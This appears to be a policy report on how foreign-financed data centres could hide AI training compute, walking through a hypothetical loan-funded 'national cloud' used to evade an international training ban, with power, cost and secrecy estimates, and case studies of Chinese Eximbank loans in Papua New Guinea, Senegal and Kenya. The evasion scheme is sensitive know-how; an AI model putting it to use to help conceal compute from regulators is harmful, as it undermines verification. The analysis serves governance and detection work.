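# Infrastructure loans and disguised data centres: how AI computing capacity could spread through host countries

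## Who finances, builds, hosts and uses a data centre

Training and running an AI model both take a great deal of computing capacity, or compute. This compute comes from specialised processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Thousands of these chips run in a data centre, a large industrial building with a heavy power supply, cooling and fast network links. A company or state organisation that wants compute for building AI models (the developer) can put its data centre at home or in another country (the host country).

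Suppose an AI developer lends a foreign government the money for a "national cloud", a data centre for tax records, hospital files and ministry websites. The developer also sends engineers, who choose the equipment, install it and stay on to run it. The government's files fill a few racks, but most of the chips train the developer's next AI model, controlled remotely from an office several thousand kilometres away. Nobody has told the public or the company that sold the chips. No one has publicly confirmed a case of this whole arrangement, so it is conjecture, but several parts of it do happen. Governments borrow abroad for national data centres, foreign companies run them, and Chinese companies rent chips in third countries.

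Foreign-funded data centres are common and usually lawful. Foreign direct investment worldwide rose 6 per cent in 2025, to $1.6 trillion. The *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, attributes the growth largely to a few very large projects, especially in AI infrastructure. France alone attracted $69 billion of data centre investment, including $43 billion for one AI campus by the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, according to Real Asset Insight's *Land markets split as data centres hit $270bn and industrial investment weakens* (2026). Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were also among the ten largest recipients. Some host countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and servers respond faster when they are close to their users. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), written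 from the American point of view, lists several security risks of building abroad but concludes that none of them "necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable".

Foreign involvement in a data centre is poor evidence of wrongdoing, because it is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, of which 537 (69%) involved the government or companies of another country.

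### Why compute is a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a government that wants to influence AI might start with the chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, but a chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time. Whoever holds it can deny a user access, if necessary by switching it off. Large AI projects need thousands of chips in one place, with a building and power supply to match, which outsiders can look for. Chips are also easy to count and to rate by speed.

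AI chips also come from very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC currently fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 scores about 15,840. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of a new US rule, lists 12 million TPP as one of the rule's thresholds. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a kind of calculation that rules on software or talent rarely allow.

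The count is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could place only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total, in a particular facility, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips without a known owner, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster anyone could have built.

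The ceiling is not much help with the national cloud, because the host government would be the chips' legitimate owner on paper. Tracing chips to their owners works against thieves and smugglers, but much less well against an owner who lets somebody else use the chips.

Sastry and colleagues describe other limits of controls on compute. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the amount of hardware a given model needs, and the controls give people a reason to divert chips or find other ways to evade them.

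### From lender to end user

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data centre into the building with its power and cooling, the hardware inside it, and the computing time the hardware produces. One company may own the building and the hardware and use the computing time itself. In a colocation data centre, a landlord owns the building and customers bring their own machines. A cloud company sells computing time online, from its own building or a landlord's. Pilz and Heim estimated that colocation landlords housed 30 to 50 per cent of the world's hardware, though their impression was that large AI clusters were mostly in their owners' own buildings.

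The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing AI infrastructure boom on and off balance sheet borrowing* describes a common structure in which investors set up a separate company for a data centre project. That company borrows money and buys or builds the data centre, a big cloud company signs a long lease, and the rent repays the lenders. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes a version in which a joint venture owns the project company, which owns the land, the servers and everything else. Separate vehicles of this kind are becoming the usual choice for such debt, according to Insurance Journal (2026), because they keep the debt off the cloud company's own balance sheet. As a result, the legal owner of a data centre often does not use its chips.

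A lender has good reason to find out who signed the lease and whether they can pay, but little reason to ask what the chips compute. Some lenders also divide the debt and sell it on. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reports that Vinay Nair, who heads a financial technology company, thinks this makes the debt more and more opaque. A pension fund that buys some of the debt probably knows little about the building.

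A chip seller knows little about what happens to its chips after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that buyers get chips directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or from resellers, including a great many small ones. A seller normally collects the customer's name, address, declared affiliations and accounts. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. However, they may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs.

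A colocation landlord supplies power and network connections and leaves customers in full control of their software, according to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025). It therefore knows how much electricity a tenant draws and how many racks the tenant fills, but does not see inside the machines. It also has physical access to the hardware, which matters if an inspector asks it to go to the machines.

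The operator, the company that runs the hardware, knows the most. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the records that cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance. An operator that sells computing time knows which account used which chips, for how long, and who pays the bill. From these records it can probably tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and it can estimate the total number of operations. It cannot see what the model is or what data went into it without looking at the customer's code and files, which customers understandably expect it not to do.

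The tenant may itself be a cloud company with its own customers. The operator then knows the tenant, but only the tenant knows the end user, the person or company whose work runs on the chips. Pilz and Heim also observe that cloud customers usually do not know where the hardware is.

In ordinary commerce, the facts about one data centre are spread among several companies, most of which have no particular reason to lie about them. With the national cloud, the developer is lender, builder, operator and main end user at once. The host government owns the building and knows roughly what a landlord would know: the electricity bill, the number of racks and perhaps the traffic on the cable. An independent operator would have held the developer's account, invoices and hours of chip use, but here the people who hold those records work for the developer. For a foreign-financed data centre, it is therefore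 probably more important to ask who runs the machines than who lent the money.

The public record often doesn't show who operates a data centre. Richardson and colleagues could identify no operator for 53 per cent of the projects they studied, or for 36 per cent of the investment by value. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the projects were only plans and may not have had an operator yet, and the researchers relied on press reports, government announcements and industry sources up to the third quarter of 2024. The operator's nationality also matters legally, because the host country's law covers what stands on its territory, while the operator's home government can claim authority over its own company abroad.

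### Four things to hide

A developer in this position could conceal that the data centre exists, how large it is, who uses it, or what they use it for.

*Existence.* An undeclared data centre is all or part of a facility that nobody has reported to those entitled to know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal undisguised facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they do not rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The national cloud's location is already public.

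The size of a data centre's building is public, but the number of chips inside is not. Electricity use gives a rough check. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of a data centre's power goes to cooling, power conversion and similar overheads. A site that draws 20 megawatts would therefore have 12 to 18 megawatts for hardware, enough for roughly 12,000 to 18,000 H100s at about one kilowatt per chip, including its server. The difference of 6,000 chips is about eight times the new US threshold. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the site's computing capacity is even less certain to an outsider who does not know which model it uses.

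A site can also hold fewer chips than its records show because some have been moved elsewhere. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, inspectors were meant to see dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already been removed.

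*User.* The chips can be where they should be, in the right number, while someone unexpected uses them remotely. Shell companies and chains of resale are the main ways to hide who that is. The usual remedy comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a firm to find out who really owns its client. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries.

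The end user may be correctly identified while the stated purpose is false, as when a training run is declared as weather forecasting or public records work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, so that a biology laboratory seeking a very large number of chips would attract attention. They rate this method as weak against a sophisticated actor, who can set up a company whose business explains the demand. A "national cloud" already has such an explanation, since a government can plausibly want almost any amount of computing. Operators' own data would be better evidence, but nobody has systematically tested whether software that distinguishes training from other work still succeeds when the customer is trying to fool it.

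The developer may be hiding these things from the host government or with its help. A host-country official who knows exactly who uses the chips can still hide that from the country that exported them.

### Three kinds of rule

Whether any of this counts as evasion depends on the rule, and there are three kinds to keep apart.

National export controls are enforceable. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US controls, announced in November that it was extending them to "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country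 under a US arms embargo, including China. This control therefore depends on who the user is. An earlier US rule on chip sales to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, also made the buyer responsible for keeping out unauthorised remote users. A Japanese developer with a Japanese parent could use the whole national cloud for its own training runs without triggering the November control, though the chips might still need a licence for the host country.

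No international agreement limits AI development yet, but there are drafts, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a ceiling for a single training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would reach the lowest ceiling in five to six weeks and the highest in about a century. A modest national cloud would therefore be a serious concern under the strictest draft but hardly matter under the loosest. For such limits, a data centre's size and use would matter much more than the user's nationality.

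Domestic regulation is the host country's own law on buildings, energy, data and companies, and it varies widely. In the European Union, as Heim and colleagues note, anyone who runs a data centre with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing equipment must report its energy use, installed power and data traffic. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, the rule covers sites with about 500 chips or more. A regulator could use the reports to estimate a site's size, but not to find out who is training what.

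The national cloud could pass all three. Using most of its chips for AI training may break no law on AI or on chips anywhere if the developer comes from a country that the US control on remote access does not cover, the sellers had any licences they needed, no agreement is in force and the host country asks for no reports. The host country's auditors might still object if the loan contract promised a data centre for public records.

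## A hypothetical case: building in a country outside an AI agreement

The national cloud is a more serious concern if it could undermine an international agreement. Suppose such an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and most countries have joined it, including the developer's home country but not the host country. The agreement, the developer and the host are invented, but the chip prices, speeds and power figures below come from real hardware.

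The threshold of 10²⁴ comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and it wants governments to halt the development of such AI. In a separate post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI warns that member states could "secretly collaborate" with them, for example by moving research to unmonitored places. Members that suspect each other of this have less reason to keep their own promises. Researchers could also relocate. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so even a few departures could matter.

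Companies in undecided countries also have a reason to lobby against joining, because firms outside the agreement would not bear the cost of complying with it and could undercut firms inside. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour make a similar argument about a ban in a single country. If the United States stopped the construction of new data centres, they write, American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. Leahy and Alfour would prefer limits that take effect only once enough countries have signed.

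*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a country that attracts AI developers in this way to a tax haven, and calls it a "compute haven". The analogy fails in an important respect, because money can reach a tax haven electronically, while a compute haven has to import its chips. The few countries that make chips have little reason to supply a place that undercuts their own rules. MIRI responds to its own worry by arguing, similarly, that outsiders without chips can do little harm. The offshoring argument is therefore strongest for chips already in the country, or on their way, when an agreement begins.

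### The scheme, stage by stage

The scheme starts with a loan of, say, $400 million from a state bank in the developer's country to the host, to build a national cloud. The host may have few other offers. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's colocation capacity in June 2025, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. The host could easily buy computing services from abroad, but then it would have no data centre of its own to show voters. The loan gives the developer a public reason to build there. It also leaves records, including a contract, an entry in the host's public debt and years of repayments. An auditor could compare the amount borrowed with what the host needs, since a few racks of servers for government files would cost far less than $400 million.

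The loan contract requires the host to hire a builder from the developer's country. The developer can then make the power supply and cooling far larger than the ministries need. The host gets a finished building without finding specialist engineers. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a major data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Even a fast project probably leaves about two years of permits, invoices and correspondence with the electricity company. Most of these records are unremarkable, but a grid connection rated for far more power than the ministries need is hard to explain.

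Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. The host's project company orders them, so the developer's name need not appear on the purchase, and the host becomes the legal owner of the most expensive equipment on the site. Manufacturers, resellers and shipping firms in other countries keep records of the sale that neither the developer nor the host can alter. These records show which building the chips went to, but they list the host's project company as the user instead of the developer.

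Because the developer's engineers run the machines, the developer controls the operating records. The host gets a data centre that works from the first day, and perhaps some training for its technicians. The engineers need visas, salaries and somewhere to live, and they remember what they did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Once the machines are in place, most new evidence will therefore be in people's memories and on their computers.

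The national cloud has to be a real service for the cover to hold. Tax officials and hospitals use it every day, and host officials who know nothing of the training can defend it honestly. The service also partly explains the guards, the cooling plant and the electricity bill. The cover's weakness is that the site uses far more power than its modest number of users would need. The timing of the power use reveals less, because ordinary data centres also run day and night.

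Finally, the developer's researchers connect from home, send their code and data to the site, and copy the finished model back. They get a model that their own country has promised not to allow, without keeping the chips on territory that inspectors can visit. The host might receive a fee, easier loan terms or use of the model. If it does not know about the training, it receives only the cloud service. The training leaves evidence in network traffic and login records. The model is also evidence if the developer releases it and it is too capable to have been trained on the developer's declared chips. The developer could keep the model for internal use, but it would then give up most of the revenue.

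### What 10,000 H100s could do

The MIRI draft gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,250 each. Ten thousand of them would cost $312.5 million, which leaves nearly $90 million of the hypothetical loan for the building, power and cooling.

The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in a common number format called FP16. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption:

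10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At this rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2.9 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 292 days. According to the draft, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this site could do the same amount of computation in about 12 days.

The result depends on the assumed computing speed. The draft's cost estimates assume 50 per cent utilisation and FP8, a less precise number format in which an H100 is twice as fast. Together, these two changes would make the site two and a half times as fast, shortening the runs to about 28 hours and 117 days.

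*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) shows how to estimate the site's electricity use. An Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, but in practice it draws about 80 per cent of that, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds another 30 to 110 per cent. Parshall uses 60 per cent, which brings the total to about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. The whole site would therefore need about 16 megawatts, as much as 13,000 average American homes, with a plausible range of 13 to 21 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which matches the server's full rating before cooling.

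A developer might now choose a newer chip than the H100. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s has about the computing power of 18 H100s and is rated at about 14.3 kilowatts, by Parshall's figures. The table keeps the assumptions about utilisation and cooling the same. The middle column shows a developer that buys the same number of newer chips, and the last column shows one that buys only enough to match the original site.

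| | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s | 4,444 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in H100s | 10,000 | 22,500 | 10,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 16 MW | 23 MW | 10 MW |
| Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 1.3 days | 2.9 days |
| Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | 292 days | 130 days | 292 days |
| Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 3.6 years | 8 years |

With newer chips, the developer can get more than double the computing power for about 40 per cent more electricity, or the same computing power for over a third less. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers would cut the smaller site's power use to about 8.5 megawatts, but they need specialised cooling equipment.

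The eight-year run in the table would make no sense, because a developer that waited could start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish sooner. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under an agreement like MIRI's, Parshall assumes these grow by 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year. As continuous rates, they add up to about 0.49, so the longest run worth starting is about two years. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

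Without an agreement, progress is much faster. Parshall puts current growth at 37 per cent a year for hardware and threefold a year for algorithms. These two alone shorten the longest sensible run to about eight and a half months, so even the 292-day run would be too long. An agreement would slow everyone else down, which would make the secret site it forbids more useful.

The site is small by commercial standards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The site could not compete with that, but it could train about 125 models a year at the size where the draft's ban begins.

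### Getting the chips

If the agreement is already in force and the chip-making countries have joined, the host will struggle to buy 10,000 chips. The developer has a much better chance if it starts earlier. It can order the chips while the sale is legal, install them in the national cloud and wait for the host to decline to join the agreement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many chips a determined government could hide in this way. Its Plan A proposes an agreement between the United States and China to track down and monitor AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly from sales records and the size of the data centres. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* includes a more detailed estimate from the project, that a competent Chinese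 effort beginning a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Ten thousand chips are about 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, so they would fit easily within the margin. But a small host would lack China's size and domestic chip industry. The project's members also say that they remain very uncertain about covert projects and that their intuitions differed.

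The comparison is also imperfect because the national cloud's chips would not be missing. Members of the agreement would know which building held the outsider's 10,000 H100s but would have no right to enter it. In their analysis of how to find hidden chips, Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and sovereignty frictions, but add that these may cause trouble before the technical limits do. Those frictions would almost certainly come first at this site.

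Buying chips early has a drawback, because they age. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon falls behind the next. MIRI also expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips wear out. The first argument is sound while the industry is advancing quickly, but it is weaker under an agreement that slows the industry down. If hardware improves by only 6 per cent a year, as in Parshall's example, a three-year-old chip is still worth having. Wear and the supply of spare parts remain problems.

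### Keeping people quiet

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the people inside a security project as its leakiest part, and gives the Manhattan Project's peak workforce as nearly 129,000. A disguised data centre needs far fewer insiders. The construction workers can know they are building a data centre, because the government has announced one. Only the engineers who see what the chips are doing, the researchers who use them, some managers and any complicit host officials need to know the secret. At a guess, that might be 50 to a few hundred people.

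Even a small group may be too large to keep a secret. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Over three years it falls to 22 per cent. With 200 people, it is 13 per cent for a single year. If the individual risk is 0.1 per cent, 200 people have an 82 per cent chance of keeping quiet for a year. Nobody knows the real risk, and people who work together do not decide independently whether to talk. Pay, patriotism, fear of prison and a belief that the agreement is a bad one would all change the odds.

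The researchers at home are probably the greater risk. They live in a member state, where international inspectors may be able to question them, as chemical weapons inspectors can already question staff at the facilities they visit. Article X of the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It* would also protect employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers who report an undeclared data centre. A technician in the host country has no such protection unless a member state offers asylum. A leak is also not proof, and the host can deny the story and point to the hospital files.

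### Depending on the host

The developer has put more than $300 million worth of chips in someone else's building, under another country's laws. Brookings notes that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that hosts gain leverage in a dispute because moving a data centre is so expensive. The warning is about American companies abroad, but it applies even more strongly to this developer. An ordinary investor can go to court or complain to its embassy, but this developer can't, because it would have to explain what it has lost.

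The host might be unable to run the site on its own. Richardson and colleagues write that whether a government's legal claim to a data centre becomes actual control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. But the host could still switch off the electricity without understanding the software. It could also sell the chips, since Brookings points out that H100s are portable enough to smuggle.

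The host could also make money by exposing the developer. MIRI wants to reward outsiders that join the agreement, for instance with access to its members' supervised data centres. The host could take the developer's loan, wait until the chips are installed and then offer to sell the secret to the members. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep offering more than they do. The developer has some protection because the host still owes the money, may depend on the developer's engineers to keep its hospitals' files available, and would have to explain its own involvement. An official who took a bribe has an especially good reason to stay silent. The developer could also keep the secret from the host government. Fewer people would then know it, but the government would have a strong reason to seize the site if it found out.

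Plan A deliberately relies on the same weakness, that a data centre abroad is easier to lose than one at home. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan suggests that the United States might put new data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada. These sites would not be hidden. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its rival's territory. Two governments that distrust each other might agree to this arrangement because the sites would be vulnerable.

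### Renting, or building at home

A developer with these problems in mind might rent computing capacity instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. At that rate, renting the capacity of the 10-megawatt site in the table would cost roughly $20 million a month, or about $2 million for the three-day run to 10²⁴ FLOP and about $190 million for the 292-day run to 10²⁶. The chips alone would cost $312 million to buy at the 2025 price, and the building takes perhaps two years. Buying would become cheaper than renting only after about 16 months of continuous use, not counting the cost of the building and electricity. A tenant can also leave when the work is done, and has no chips for the host to seize.

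Chinese companies offer a real-world comparison because they have a strong motive to look for compute abroad. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said they were short of compute because of US export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital. Many have rented it abroad. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of American chip rules, attributed much of the planned growth of data centres in Malaysia to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This is some evidence that developers rent when they can, although a successful secret site would not appear in the comparison.

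The main drawback of renting under an agreement is that an independent operator keeps the records and may have to hand them over. The disguised data centre involves more money, delay and risk, but it lets the developer control those records. That control is of little use to a company that wants to train one model at 10²⁴ FLOP, though it could be very valuable to a government that wants to work above the limit for several years.

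Such a government might do better to build at home, where it controls the police, the secrecy laws and the airspace, and where no host government can demand more in return. It could hide the chips inside an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall considers 20,000 H100s, which draw 32 megawatts, and finds about fifty American industrial sites large enough to mask them, including refineries and steel mills. That is few enough for inspectors to visit, if the agreement gave them access.

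The government could instead spread the work over many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. The draft requires reporting only above 16 H100s, so 10,000 chips could be split into 625 groups that are each small enough to go unreported. Parshall finds that splitting a run this way usually adds little computation, unless there are many groups with limited memory and slow connections. It would also be hard to staff 625 sites and keep them all secret.

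For a government that can keep inspectors away from its own industrial sites, building at home looks better than building abroad. A foreign site makes sense only if inspections at home are strict, commercial operators check their customers, and the host will keep inspectors out for years. An effective agreement would create the first two conditions, and the host's refusal to join might create the third. The developer would still need chips, which are easiest to get before the agreement starts. The riskiest period is therefore probably the year or two of negotiations, when governments expect the limits but chip sales are still legal.

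## State loans for national data centres in Africa and the Pacific

In the national cloud case, the loan, the builder and the engineers all come from the developer's country. Chinese lenders and companies have offered packages like this for well over a decade. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports and construction abroad, has lent money to Papua New Guinea, Senegal and Kenya for government data centres. The Chinese technology company Huawei was the contractor for all three.

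Papua New Guinea's loan is the oldest. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 359 million government concessional loan* describes a plan to connect government offices by broadband and build a main data centre in the capital, Port Moresby, for email, the civil registry and departmental records. AidData, a research lab at the College of William and Mary in the United States, tracks Chinese lending through public sources such as debt registers, official gazettes and parliamentary websites.

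Senegal's loan paid for 2,565 kilometres of fibre-optic cable as well as a data centre at Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 530 million government concessional loan*. Kenya's loan is for a "National Cloud Data Center" at Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan* lists a government cloud service, traffic systems and a public security network as parts of the same project.

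| | Papua New Guinea | Senegal | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | RMB 359 million ($53 million) | RMB 530 million (about $83 million) | RMB 1.225 billion (about $180 million) |
| Loan signed | December 2010 | November 2015 | April 2019 |
| Terms | unknown | unknown | 2% interest over 19.5 years, with a 7-year grace period |
| Data centre | in use from 2018 | inaugurated in 2021 | first phase finished in 2020 |

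Kenya's loan terms are generous. Money due in 2038 is worth much less than money today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, Kenya's repayments are worth about 44 per cent of the sum lent. A government with few other offers would find such terms hard to refuse, even if it had doubts about the contractor.

The project has been slow. By June 2022, its planned completion date, Kenya owed RMB 602 million, about half of the full loan. The first phase of the data centre was ready in July 2020, and ministries announced that they would move their data there. Kenya also planned to sell the data centre's services to private customers. Commercial customers would make a hidden user harder to spot, because the data centre would then legitimately run work unrelated to the government.

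It can be hard to tell which loan paid for which building. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* attributes the Diamniadio data centre to a 2018 loan, but its notes also mention financing of $83.3 million, which fits the 2015 loan. Data Center Dynamics' *A new Government data center is being built in Senegal* gives a cost of 46 billion CFA francs (about $83 million at the time), which also fits the 2015 loan. A Boston University database lists another $148 million for the same site in 2021, which AidData has not confirmed. An auditor would have to sort this out before comparing the amount borrowed with what the ministries need.

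### Tied lending

Tied lending requires the borrower to spend the loan with companies from the lender's country. Many governments lend this way to support their exporters. The condition can cover only part of the loan. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) describes a $1 billion loan to Ecuador from China Development Bank, another state bank. Ecuador could spend 80 per cent of it on a broad range of projects, but the other 20 per cent had to go on goods and services from selected Chinese contractors.

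The data centre loans are more specific, because each pays for work by Huawei. Huawei signed its contract in Papua New Guinea in September 2010, more than three months before the loan, and its contract in Kenya in June 2017, 22 months before the loan. According to Data Center Dynamics, Kenya's ICT ministry and Huawei conceived the project together, so the company that would do the work helped decide what the country needed. Papua New Guinea's later loan for digital television also came after the contract, which a Chinese state builder had signed about two years earlier. AidData expects that loan to cover the contract's whole cost.

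The first contract can also influence later purchases. Papua New Guinea's minister for state enterprises, Sasindran Muthuvel, reportedly implied that Eximbank's funding had required the country to use Huawei equipment in its telephone networks. According to Business Advantage PNG's *Huawei’s data centre in Papua New Guinea exposed and other business stories*, the local operators then had to return to Huawei to connect their networks. The complaint was about a separate $470 million telecoms programme, but a data centre's owner could have the same problem with spare parts and software.

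The main benefit of a tied loan to a developer disguising a data centre's purpose is the lack of competition. In an open tender, rival builders would study the specifications, and one might ask why a data centre for tax records needs 16 megawatts. When the contractor has already been chosen, fewer outsiders have a reason to read the specifications.

Eximbank also financed an undersea cable for Papua New Guinea, with a credit of $229.1 million. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $229.1 million preferential buyer’s credit* lists Huawei's local subsidiary and the state company PNG DataCo among the companies that carried out the project. If one contractor builds both the data centre and the cable, fewer independent companies could notice unusual traffic.

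However, the host country may run the data centre itself. Senegal's state IT agency was to manage Diamniadio, while Huawei provided equipment and technical support. Unlike in the hypothetical case, this arrangement leaves the operating records with the host, at least formally. These loans are therefore good evidence that finance and construction are supplied together, but weaker evidence that the lender's country keeps control of the machines.

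### Confidentiality clauses

A loan contract could reveal the sum, the purpose and the contractor, but the borrower may have promised to keep it secret. Gelpern, Horn and colleagues collected 100 contracts, worth $36.6 billion, between Chinese state lenders and 24 developing countries. China Eximbank's standard clause requires the borrower to keep all the terms "strictly confidential" and not to disclose anything about the agreement to third parties without the bank's written consent, unless the law requires it. The researchers also examined 142 contracts between Cameroon and other lenders, and only two, both from France's development agency, had a similar clause.

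Secrecy clauses are fairly new in Eximbank's contracts. In *How China Lends 2.0*, Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues expanded the collection to 371 contracts and found that 2 per cent of Eximbank's contracts before 2014 bound the borrower to secrecy, compared with 82 per cent between 2015 and 2025. Some borrowers have avoided the clause, including Mongolia, whose loan agreements with Eximbank after 2016 do not contain one.

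These numbers probably make Chinese lending look more open than it is, because they come from contracts that were already public somewhere. A government that publishes no contracts is unlikely to appear in the collection.

The clause allows disclosure required by law, so it does not override laws that require parliament to approve foreign loans or see the contracts. Where no such law exists, a finance minister could cite the clause when refusing to show members of parliament the terms. Gelpern and colleagues found no court case enforcing a secrecy clause, but a lender can apply pressure without going to court. After journalists released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan to Ecuador, China Development Bank complained to the finance ministry, demanded an investigation of the leak and hinted that it might withhold future loans.

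The host government's disclosure practices may affect what the public learns about a loan more than a secrecy clause does. Kenya borrowed in 2019, when such clauses were common, yet its Treasury's debt register shows how much it owed each year. The terms of Papua New Guinea's 2010 loan are still unknown, although the clauses were rare at the time. Two loans are not much evidence, but they suggest that requiring hosts to publish their debts could reveal more than changing lenders' contracts.

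Other clauses could affect a host that wanted to join an AI agreement. In the 2021 study, more than 90 per cent of the Chinese contracts allowed the lender to demand immediate repayment after significant changes in law or policy in either country. Nobody wrote these clauses with AI in mind, and the study does not systematically cover how lenders use them. But joining an agreement that shut down or opened up a Chinese-financed data centre might count as such a change, and the host would have to consider whether it could repay the loan immediately.

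### The security review in Port Moresby

Papua New Guinea's data centre has had the closest outside examination of the three. Huawei officially completed the project in July 2014, but the data centre did not start operating until 2018, and the government had not set aside enough money to run it. Data Center Dynamics reported that software licences expired, nobody replaced the worn-out batteries, and only a handful of departments moved in. Papua New Guinea asked Australia for financial help, which led to a security review.

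According to the NZ Herald, Papua New Guinea's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the 65-page review of the data centre, and a contractor hired by Australia's foreign ministry in 2019 wrote it. The Australian Financial Review obtained a copy, and the review's findings became public in August 2020 in reports such as RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020).

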